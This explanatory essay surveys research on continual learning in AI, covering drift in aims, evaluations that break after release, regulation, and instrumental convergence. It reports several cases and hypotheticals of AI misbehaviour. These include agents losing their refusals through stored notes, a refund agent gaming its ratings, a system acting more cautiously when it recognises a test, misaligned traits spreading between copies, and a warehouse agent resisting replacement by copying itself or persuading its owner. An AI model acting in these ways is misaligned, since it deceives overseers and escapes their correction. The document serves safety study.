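Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where a system keeps what it has learned:

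- **Within a session.** The system builds up information during a conversation or task and loses it at the end. A chatbot that a user has asked for metric units will use them until the conversation closes.
- **Through stored memory.** The system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay the same. The store may hold facts about the user, instructions, or small programs that the system has written for itself.
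- **Through changed weights.** Experience after release alters the network itself, and the alteration lasts.

Learning within a session and learning through stored memory are already in wide use, but changing a model's weights as it learns after release is mostly still research. In December 2025, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The nearest product he mentioned was Cursor's Tab model, a narrower system that helps programmers write code and that the company was updating several times a day.

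The examples reported in autumn 2026 were still research. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented in October. Their model holds new information in short-term memory while it is in use. It then stops taking input and "sleeps". During sleep, it moves the information into weights it had not used before, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones. It also practises on examples it generates itself, though people still set the training rules. When the researchers taught it one unfamiliar language after another, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones.

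A preprint from November goes further in that the model chose the changes. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded answers on practice problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

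Some writers don't count stored memory as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reserves the term for changes to the weights, because deleting a harmful document from memory is easy, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. That is a good reason to treat memory and weights differently when something needs repair. But experiments have found that a system's behavior may change from month to month even when its weights are fixed.

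People may also see learning where there is none. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system can fill its memory store, or do better on one task, without learning anything durable. To count as learning, an improvement has to last, survive later experiences, be revised when the facts change, and carry over to tasks the system has not seen.

### How a system's aims could change in use

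The 2026 series on continual learning gives three ways in which a system's aims might change after release. The most direct way is through its training data. A company can remove training exercises that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct, but a system that learns on the job gets much of its later training from the job, which rewards whatever the employer measures. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how work changes people. Employees who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating customers. The post cites an experiment that rewarded an agent for concealment, whatever the researchers' purpose. They trained it to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs that an AI had written it.

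A habit that a system picks up in sales might spread to its other work, since the experiments with insecure code showed that narrow training can have wide effects. The post suggests regular character training to reinforce the traits a developer wants. A developer could give the system a little of this training each night before putting it back to work. This would restore some of the developer's influence, but the night's training would have to outweigh whatever the system had learned that day.

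A system might also change its aims by thinking about them. Ngo uses the term value systematization for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. A person does this if they start with ordinary moral intuitions, decide that most of them were really about welfare, and become a utilitarian. The outcome may be something many people welcome, such as more concern for animals, or something almost everyone would find atrocious, such as killing people to end their suffering.

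The post offers several reasons why a system employed to run a warehouse might start doing moral philosophy. A model that has learned to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be both, and may respond by ranking one above the other. Some developers also encourage reflection. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will reach values it endorses after careful thought. A change in how a system understands the world can also unsettle its values. A human example is the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity is no more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's.

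Language models can already reason in this way during a conversation, but they normally lose their conclusions when it ends. With continual learning, a system could keep them. One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. But according to the post, any long plan contains smaller goals that a capable agent has to be able to question, though this questioning might never reach the agent's highest aims.

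The remaining route is spread between copies. If thousands of copies of a model share one memory, a trait that arises in one can reach the others. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that this favours traits such as a desire for long-term influence, because a copy that wants influence has a reason to pass its aims on. A liking for short sentences gives a copy no such reason. Even modest efforts by each copy could make a large difference to how far a trait spreads. Suppose 100 copies have a trait, and each affected copy passes it to 0.8 others on average. There would be about 11 new cases in the tenth round. If the average were 1.2, there would be about 619.

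Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives a real example of spread, though it didn't involve long-term planning. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, where its copies could read one another's posts. Redwood Research considers spread the most plausible near-term way for an AI system to become consistently hostile to its developers. But when it published this in spring 2026, it thought the outcome quite unlikely because models were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

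The series includes a small survey of ten AI safety researchers, one of whom asked for their answers to be left out. Eight out of nine expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three out of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to do most of the world's jobs. Five out of seven thought there was a less than 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. The answers to each forecasting question were spread over 70 percentage points. The survey shows little more than that these researchers disagree. Its organisers call it low-effort, and Mallen, one of the respondents, was also the source of one of the arguments.

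### Experiments on drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed early evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that improve themselves through experience, and called it "misevolution" when this led to unintended harm.

One experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. Over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, the agent wrote down strategies from its earlier attempts. When the researchers then asked it for harmful code, it refused 54.4% of requests with the strategies in its prompt, down from 99.4% without them, though its weights had not changed. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, refusals recovered only to 66.9%. Repeating the test with an equally long but unrelated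 text in the prompt would help show how much of the fall in refusals came from the content of the strategies.

Another experiment resembled reward hacking. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the ratings they had earned. In one case, a medical assistant whose history favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. On average across the models tested, about 72% of responses were unsafe with the histories, and none were unsafe without them. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the experiment shows that a misleading memory can lead to unsafe responses, but gives little evidence of how often a system would form such a memory by itself.

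So they also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated users. Its safety stayed steady for 50 rounds and collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. They tested its safety with only ten questions at each point, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain, but the records of its actions make the cause fairly clear.

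Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. The models became less safe as this training went on, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training. These were fairly small models in a laboratory, and some were base models, which companies normally train further before release.

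Testers can miss a slow decline in safety if they compare each version only with the one before. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safety compliance with each generation of updates. After 50 generations it would keep 0.99^50, or about 60%, of its original level. The example is hypothetical and assumes that nobody corrects the system along the way. An alarm triggered by a 2% drop from one version to the next would never go off, but one triggered by a 5% drop from the released version would go off at the sixth generation.

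Some evaluations don't compare an updated system with the version first released. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a test for driving software that receives repeated updates, scores each update against the version originally put on the road. None of the three earlier driving tests it examines does this. Those earlier tests also don't count the cases that got worse or repeat the training with different random choices. Without such repeats, testers can't tell whether a change in the system came from the order of its experiences or from random variation.

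*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of experience by pairing each learning agent with one that could not learn. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records filled 89 files. The learning agents first did ordinary tasks, during which they could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both kinds of agent tasks in which a useful habit might do harm. For example, an assistant that had learned to combine all of a user's records for a medical appointment might do the same when an employer asked a question.

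The researchers searched for safety tests that the learning agents would fail and their non-learning partners would pass, starting from tasks that the partners completed safely. On the resulting 720 tests, the learning agents failed 316 and their partners failed none. All the tasks tried during the search give a fairer comparison. On these, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their partners failed 833 (24%). Even this count may exaggerate the difference, since the search kept steering the tasks towards cases where learning caused trouble. Learning also made the agents more useful, as they completed 47% of the tasks in the final tests, compared with 36% for their partners.

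The type of change also mattered. The failure rates in the table come from the 720 selected tests, so they are better for comparing with one another than for estimating ordinary risk. The last column shows how many harmful outputs a program could stop by checking the written reasoning of one of the models, Kimi K2.5.

| What the agent could rewrite | Safety tests failed | Harmful outputs stopped |
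|---|---|---|
| Its instructions | 38.8% | 90.0% |
| Its memory procedures | 37.1% | 88.9% |
| Its tools and skills | 55.8% | 54.8% |

Tools were harder to monitor because the fault could be in the tool itself. One agent wrote a program that hid private details only when asked to. The agent could later use the program with reasoning that looked harmless and still expose the details.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary use can weaken safety behaviour, even when nobody attacks the system. They are weaker evidence for premise 4, which is about aims. When an agent stops refusing harmful requests because its notes are full of advice on finishing the job, it may have learned a bad rule without changing its aims. The agent in the refund experiment came closer to a changed aim, because it began to pursue high ratings in ways that didn't serve the business. None of the experiments followed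 an agent through months of real work.

### Why it helps if changes are bounded and readable

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that all the risks it describes are much more severe if a system's changes are unbounded and opaque. Changes are unbounded if they can take the system arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined, and opaque if people can't find out what the system has learned, as they could by opening a text file, for instance.

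Limiting what a system can learn keeps old test results relevant. If a warehouse system can learn the layout of the shelves but can't alter its rules on spending, last year's tests of its spending are still some evidence of how it will spend now. Storing what the system learns in readable form makes mistakes easier to find and reverse. A manager who reads the note "customers stop complaining if the form is hard to find" can delete it and check what else the system learned that week. If the same lesson is spread across billions of weights, she may see only that complaints have fallen.

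Limiting the size of a change doesn't necessarily limit its effects. The Rio Times mentions an experiment from November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A developer who promised to change no more than 1% of a system's weights could therefore still change its behavior substantially, so a useful limit has to apply to what the system does.

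Memory can be harmful even when people can read it. The agent built on Qwen3-Coder became less safe through ordinary written notes. If an agent's notes run to thousands of pages, nobody may have time to read them. Text is also easy to copy. An agent whose acquired personality is stored in a few files could copy them to start another agent with the same personality, whereas stealing a large model's weights is much harder.

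The safer design may also be less capable. Byrnes argues that a system could never build up whole new fields of knowledge in its context window alone, and would need to keep changing its weights. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that a system can build up more knowledge in files outside its weights than this implies, although that work drew on a subject people had already developed for centuries. If Byrnes is right, companies could use readable memory for most office work but would be tempted to use opaque weight changes for research. The series predicts that they will keep systems with changing weights mainly inside the company and release fixed copies at intervals. It warns that competition, including from freely downloadable models, could push them to release the changing version.

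### Why tests before release lose force

The developer now usually makes the last change to a model before people use it. If users might give the model a bad habit, the developer can train it away and test the result. The series calls this a last-mover advantage, which the developer loses if the system keeps learning in use.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a system might change after release, using the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change when users accept or reject its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests and goes on sale. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about attacks. Other users object when it refuses their requests, and because most of them have legitimate purposes, it learns to give way. It might also learn to recognise the formal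 style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. The report on its original safety tests is then no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked the system.

Some companies remove dangerous material, such as details of weapons, from the text they train on. A model that retains what it reads after release could still learn this material from users, who might supply it in pieces too small for a filter to detect.

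Testers could give a model a realistic memory before release and see how it behaves. But a real memory contains chains of events in which each step depended on the one before, sometimes over months, and an invented memory of the same size may lack those connections. Testers could instead keep testing after release, but the number of tests grows quickly if every user's copy learns separately. Running 3,000 tests a week on each of a million copies would be three billion tests a week.

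The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the concern that repeated testing might also teach the system how to pass. This seems avoidable in principle. Testers can copy the system, switch off learning in the copy and test it, as Das and colleagues did with their assistants. This works only if no information about the tests reaches the version in use.

Another proposal is to monitor the network's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which 50 features inside a model made it refuse harmful requests, they could check that those features still worked after each update, which would be much quicker than testing every possible request. The check might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet, since current methods describe a network that doesn't change.

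Companies' own risk assessments have been slow to address how models might change after release. Redwood Research reviewed several in spring 2026, including reports from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, and found that only Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model discussed misaligned aims spreading between copies in use. Anthropic argued that Mythos was not careful or strategic enough to spread such aims without someone noticing soon. Redwood largely agreed, but pointed out that this argument would stop holding as models improved.

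### Forecasting a changing system

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers should study the path a system takes as well as the point where it starts. Their idea can be written as two equations:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

b(t) = g(s(t))

- s(t) is the system's state after t sessions, meaning its weights and everything it has stored.
- x(t) is what the system experiences in the next session.
- F is the rule by which experience changes the state.
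- b(t) is the system's behavioural profile, a list of measurements of what it can do and what it tends to do.
- g is the relation between the state and the behaviour that testers can measure.

Ordinary tests before release measure b(0). The series b(0), b(1), b(2) and so on is the behavioural trajectory.

To learn about trajectories, testers would put a system through long periods of simulated work, with both well-meaning and hostile users. They would periodically pause its learning and measure its profile. They could use the records to train a second program to forecast how a released copy's profile will change and estimate how certain the forecast is. Some of the tools already exist. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), for example, gives a system an ordered series of problems, sometimes changing the environment partway through, and measures whether the system benefits from experience. Testers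 could add safety measurements to the same kind of sequence.

Mathematicians who study changing systems know two reasons why such forecasts might fail. One is sensitivity to small differences. Weather forecasts become unreliable after a certain time because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors later. Suppose, hypothetically, that a forecast of an AI system's behaviour starts with an error of 0.1%, and that the error doubles with each session. After n sessions it would be:

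0.1% × 2^n

The error reaches 6.4% after six sessions and 12.8% after seven. If the forecast is useless once the error passes 10%, it lasts for six sessions. Better measurement that cut the starting error from 0.1% to 0.01% would postpone the failure only from the seventh session to the tenth.

Developers might avoid this by choosing an update rule that shrinks differences, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call contractive. If each session halved the existing error and added a new error of 0.1%, the total would never reach 0.2%. But because the rule would halve every difference that past experience makes, it would also halve the effect of each lesson. After seven sessions, less than 1% of that effect would remain unless something repeated the lesson. A useful learner has to preserve some differences for a long time, so developers would have to decide which ones, perhaps letting facts last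 while making changes in conduct fade.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several end states, known as attractors, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. For example, a hypothetical customer-service system grants some share of doubtful refund requests, and its memory reinforces whatever it does most often. If the odds of granting a refund square after each session, odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, then 81 to 16.

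| Sessions | Refunds granted, first copy | Refunds granted, second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 3 | 4% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Any copy that starts below 50% ends up refusing almost everyone, while any copy that starts above it ends up paying almost everyone. If testers ran a thousand simulations that all began below 50%, they would see the same ending every time and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that no other ending was possible. Yet the system isn't hard to predict once they know its starting point, so either obstacle can occur without the other.

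The sudden collapse in the refund experiment by Shao and colleagues looks like a system crossing a boundary of this kind, but a single path can't show how many end states there are. Nobody yet knows how common these obstacles are in AI systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that one clear example would prove that a system has the problem, but ruling it out would be much harder. Hostile users increase the risk because they can search for the experience that sends the system over the boundary.

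Suggested precautions include a gate that decides which experiences may change the system, and a circuit breaker that pauses its learning or restores an earlier state. Neither requires an accurate long-range forecast of how the system will change. If forecasts become unreliable after six sessions, a developer could compare the system with its released version every three sessions and reverse any harmful change. Reversal works better for a text memory than for actions the system has already taken, since restoring its memory won't recover money it has paid out.

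Pacchiardi and colleagues expect existing filters on a system's output to still stop plainly harmful answers, but to miss new abilities and habits or detect them too late. In older research on machines that learn from a stream of data, engineers can retest the machine after every step. That is feasible for a program that only sorts spam, but a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user has far too many tasks and copies to retest every time.

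### What continual learning could improve

The same ability to change could make some problems easier to fix. If a system behaves badly in an unforeseen situation, its developer could correct it promptly and the correction would last. Today, companies often deal with such faults by adding another instruction to the model's prompt. The series suggests that retraining might be more robust, but warns that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good conduct as well.

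Readable memories would also let investigators see what a system knew when it acted, in addition to the reasoning it wrote down at the time. A reader of the series suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be better evidence of its values than what it says, because the choice is harder to fake. A system that remembers its past actions could also explain them more accurately, if it is honest. Current models may lose the record of their earlier reasoning before anyone asks about it.

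These benefits depend heavily on the design. If a system learned through opaque changes to its weights, people would have much less to read, and a correction might have unexpected effects elsewhere. The case is stronger for text memories, and the memory experiments support part of it. Shao and colleagues could trace the refund agent's collapse to a particular event because they had a record of what had happened. However, they found the cause after the agent had changed, and a business would want to find it before then.

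### Rules written for fixed models

Many AI rules treat a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend points to the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, parts of which apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Lawmakers use computing power as a rough guide to what a model can do, but it becomes a worse guide if the model gains abilities later. A law based on it could then fail to cover a small model that had learned something dangerous in a laboratory.

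Audits have a similar weakness. A regulator might establish that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the model might then gradually learn the missing knowledge while a drug company uses it. Documents that describe a model's abilities would go out of date. People can identify a fixed model by its name and date, but a model that changes a little every hour has no natural point at which it becomes a new version.

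Continual learning would also make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an agent who uses it every day unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably could not have noticed it, while the developer has the expertise but was not present when the change happened. With fixed models, the companies that understand a system best are usually also the ones that decide how it behaves, which makes them a natural target for regulation. Continual learning would give some of that control to people who know much less about the system. For the same reason, it could weaken laws that regulate a company's practices rather than its individual models.

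The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible responses. Regulators could require a new evaluation whenever a system differs too much from the version they approved, or require developers to log what it has learned. Developers could separate the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety. Approval could become a continuing process, with regulators able to check a system's behavior at any time. None of these is fully developed. A rule that applied only when the weights changed would have missed the agent built on Qwen3-Coder, which lost nearly half of its refusals while its weights stayed the same.

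Monitoring every copy would reduce users' privacy, because a record of what a personal assistant has learned is largely a record of someone's life. As an alternative, Wilf-Townsend mentions regulating how developers allow their models to change. That would keep more of the responsibility with the companies that have the expertise and involve less surveillance of users, but someone would need to work out in advance which kinds of learning to allow.

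## Whether generality, agency or power raises the stakes

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish three properties that can raise the stakes: generality, agency and power. Premise 5 is that a general learner's failures could be wide and hard to reverse. But a program that controls a region's water supply could also do terrible damage, even if it can only open and close valves.

Generality here means general-purpose learning, and agency means acting in pursuit of an aim. Power is how much a system can change in the world. It depends partly on the system's skill and partly on what people have connected it to, so giving a model access to a bank account increases its power. Some of the examples in this table are hypothetical.

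| | Little power | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system without agency | An app that names plants from photographs | A model that designs dangerous viruses on request |
| Narrow agent | A program that plays CoinRun | A program that runs a region's water supply |
| General system without agency | A chatbot that answers one student's questions on any subject | A model that answers research questions in every science for anyone who asks |
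| General agent | An office assistant that can only write drafts | A system that runs a large company and controls its money and computers |

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that generality seems to be a matter of degree. He thought that systems' independence and the length of time over which they act might also increase smoothly.

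The properties may also develop together. In AXRP's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo explains that a system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but these are not enough for work that lasts for months, varies widely or comes with few examples. Training a system for long projects might therefore also make it more general. Language models, however, became broad before they could do much on their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff copied short pieces of code from early chatbots into their own files. Agents that could write and edit whole files came later, in 2025 and 2026.

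### More actions and fewer human advantages

Generality gives an agent more ways to pursue its aim, including harmful ones. Suppose the warehouse system, whose aim is to keep recorded complaints low, learns that its owner plans to replace it. If it can only order stock, it can do little to stop this. If it has also learned to write software, negotiate and move money, it could copy itself to another computer, talk the owner out of the plan, or pay someone to delay it. It could also combine these skills in ways that nobody would think of when testing each skill separately.

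Generality also leaves people with fewer advantages over the system. AI Impacts, a research project that collects arguments about AI, gives the example of a calculator, which is better than any human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. People can defeat a narrow system by using abilities it lacks, for instance by unplugging a chess computer. This gets harder as a system gains more of those abilities.

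A common form of this argument compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, sums up the argument as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", though he calls the logic "very far from airtight". One objection is that humans may owe their dominance to culture, which Pope also stresses, rather than to individual cleverness. If so, a single AI system cleverer than any person might still be weaker than a society. But copies of an AI system can also share what they learn, so the objection is less reassuring when thousands of copies work together.

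### Subgoals that suit almost any aim

An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to prove theorems would both benefit from more computers, and neither could finish its work after being switched off. Researchers use "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final aims have reason to pursue the same subgoals. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, lists self-preservation, gaining resources and keeping one's aims unchanged as subgoals of this kind. She expects sufficiently advanced systems to develop such drives by default, whatever their objective.

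The argument needs several assumptions:

- The system chooses actions for their effect on some aim.
- It understands that the subgoal would help, and has actions available that could achieve it.
- The aim is large or lasting enough for the subgoal to be worth the effort.
- Nothing else the system aims at, and no limit imposed by people, outweighs the benefit.

Deep Blue meets the first assumption but not the second. More processors would have helped it win, but no chess move could have got it any. Generality strengthens the argument because a general learner could discover both that a subgoal is useful and how to achieve it.

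The length of the task matters. A robot that packs 10 crates a day could stop packing for one day to obtain a second robot, and the pair would then pack 20 a day. This would increase the total packed only if the task lasted more than two days.

| Time available | Crates packed alone | Crates packed if it obtains a second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 0 |
| 2 days | 20 | 20 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 1,980 |

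The robot has a strong reason to acquire resources for a hundred-day job but none for a one-day job. Drexler (2019) argues more generally in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a highly intelligent system working on a bounded task need not want to preserve itself or gain resources. He links these subgoals closely to final aims of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future.

A bounded task helps only if the system treats it as finished at some point. If the robot aims to be as certain as possible that it has packed ten crates, it could always use another camera to count them again.

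Garfinkel mainly objects to predicting what real systems will do from what most possible aims would lead to. Suppose an aeroplane has 100 windows, each either open or closed. There are more than 10^30 combinations, and only one has every window closed. But nobody would predict that airlines will fly with open windows, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Garfinkel says anyone making a prediction has to consider whether the process that produces a technology favours benign designs, since this could outweigh the large number of bad ones.

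This is a good objection to any argument that simply counts possible aims, but it doesn't show that training favours good aims. A wrong aim can be harder to notice than an open window, and the CoinRun agents' wrong aim went unnoticed in training. How much the subgoals raise the stakes therefore depends partly on premise 4, though premise 5 is otherwise independent of it.

### The intelligence explosion as a further step

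None of this requires AI systems to improve themselves. Good added that step when he argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If he was right, a system that people could still control might soon have successors they couldn't.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the word "unquestionably". Even if AI could do all the work of AI research, each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or progress might have to wait for something AI can't supply. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take 50 days each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it to 50.5. However fast that step becomes, the total can't fall below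 50 days. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress limited in this way a growth spurt.

They also point out that the process doesn't require general ability. A system could be excellent at making training more efficient and much weaker at most other work, so AI research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy. Generality affects how far the gains spread beyond the laboratory.

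Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, wrote her essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. She wrote it because sceptics often dismissed concerns about AI safety by dismissing the idea of an intelligence explosion. She thought an explosion was relatively likely but not inevitable. Even if she knew it was impossible, she would still expect general AI to put human survival at risk.

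She gives six reasons:

- Companies and governments have incentives to build the most powerful AI they can, as quickly as possible.
- Advanced systems would develop the shared subgoals.
- A system may do what people asked for in a way they didn't want.
- It is difficult to specify human values.
- A system could understand those values without adopting them.
- A general system with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them.

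Narrow systems already carry a risk of unwanted results. In one of her examples, researchers used a program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but it designed a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. The researchers could presumably switch that circuit off. Her point about copying is more relevant to premise 5, because shutting down one machine would not stop a system that had spread to thousands.

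People disagree about whether slower progress would leave enough time to respond. Krakovna doubts that governments and universities could keep up even if AI took months or years to overtake people. Garfinkel is more hopeful about gradual progress, since developers would probably see less serious versions of a fault first. Both could be right, because people can see a problem coming and still not handle it well enough. Garfinkel himself gives climate change as an example.

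Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* makes a similar argument with fewer assumptions. It imagines a system already close to the best anyone could build, so the system can improve itself only somewhat. The essay assumes that this system has a harmful aim and no safeguards, and argues that it would still be dangerous. This supports the view that a general system could do great harm without an intelligence explosion, but not the view that a system would acquire such an aim.

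### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, a milder version of Good's idea. Such acceleration requires only that AI can speed up its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or computers for training. They define an intelligence explosion, by contrast, as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time.

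The feedback runs through algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of the same ability. Better efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models do more research, and the research improves efficiency again. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

r × e × c > 1

- r is the return to research, the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort.
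- e is how strongly research effort rises when models become more capable.
- c is how strongly models' capability rises when efficiency improves.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their figures, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

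Suppose that r is 1, which roughly reproduces the 15% threshold. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, and at 9% per point this raises research productivity by about 0.6%. That leads to a further 0.6% gain in efficiency, then 0.36%, and so on. Because each gain is smaller than the last, the total levels off at about 2.5%, including the original 1%. Above the threshold, each gain would be larger than the one before.

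The 9% figure is imprecise because it depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary widely. In one survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview put the gain at roughly 4 times. Companies also publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI for research. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also finds that the effect of each point has been increasing.

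The calculation leaves out revenue from better models, which could also speed up progress by paying for more computers and data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, or can start to feed on itself before anyone sees it accelerate. Companies that share improvements might cross the threshold together even if none crosses it alone. Krakovna's conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate, but people would have less time to correct a system if the figure passed 15%.

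### Narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that debates about AGI distract from more immediate threats. A hostile expert could develop a new biological weapon using a model that was good at biology and little else. Large-scale cyberattacks wouldn't require general intelligence either. Because AI ability is so uneven, the article predicts that the first risks to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

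A model that is neither general nor an agent could design a virus for a person who supplies the aim and carries out the plan. Once released, the virus may spread worldwide, and nobody can recall it. The possibility of such irreversible harm is a strong reason to reject the idea that only general systems matter.

However, Transformer accepts that some risks do depend on AGI, including loss of human control. A model that helps a terrorist has done what its user wanted, while premise 5 is about a system's own failures. The precautions differ too. If developers know the dangerous subject in advance, they can test for it and restrict access. After an attack begins, people can arrest the attacker, and the model won't work against them by itself. A general agent that resisted correction would keep causing harm while people tried to repair the damage already done.

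Ngo and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, debated whether gradual harm also requires general agents. In Christiano's scenario, people select AI systems by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. Police forces might reduce recorded crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might increase profits by manipulating customers. Over time, these measured goals could determine society's future more than human intentions do.

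Ngo took the scenario to be about narrow systems without agency and doubted that such systems could cause so much trouble. He argued that to hide rising crime for years, an AI system would have to anticipate surveys, journalists and public opposition. That would require broad reasoning and long-term planning, so the danger would come from a general agent. Christiano replied that he had never meant the systems to be narrow or without agency, and that the distinction mattered little to his argument. After that, Ngo no longer fully endorsed this part of his criticism.

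They still disagreed about what such systems would aim at. Ngo thought a system trained on many short tasks would probably learn to follow instructions, and would then do the same on longer tasks. Christiano thought it might equally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, which leads to different behaviour once the system can fool that person. They also discussed Facebook's news feed, which may increase political division without planning to. Ngo thought the feed steered society in a weak sense. Christiano compared it to a toaster that steers the world towards more toast. The feed's side effect doesn't become more effective at shaping the future just because the technology improves.

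Agency could make a harm harder to fix. If a news feed divides people by accident, changing how it ranks posts may reduce the harm, but a system with the goal of dividing them could look for another way. Ngo's other concerns about narrow AI were mostly about how people might use it, such as to spread propaganda, build more destructive weapons, or keep a small group in power indefinitely. He called his discussion of these risks very speculative.

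### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

Drexler accepts that AI could become able to do almost any task, but denies that this requires a general agent. He proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, including developing new services. If an employer wanted AI to check contracts, some systems would help describe the job and others would build and test a contract checker, which wouldn't need to learn anything else once it was finished.

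The collection as a whole would then have general-purpose learning, but the product in use wouldn't. Drexler argues that researchers too easily assume an AI must both learn and do the task, as people do. A company can use experience from a million cars to develop better driving software, then install a fixed version that can't develop software itself. This would make ordinary testing more useful, since each product would have a stated purpose and wouldn't change after its tests.

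A service can have a narrow purpose and still draw on broad knowledge. A translation system might translate better if it understood history, psychology and chemistry, but its task would still end when it had produced the text. Drexler's safeguard is therefore to limit the system's task rather than what it knows.

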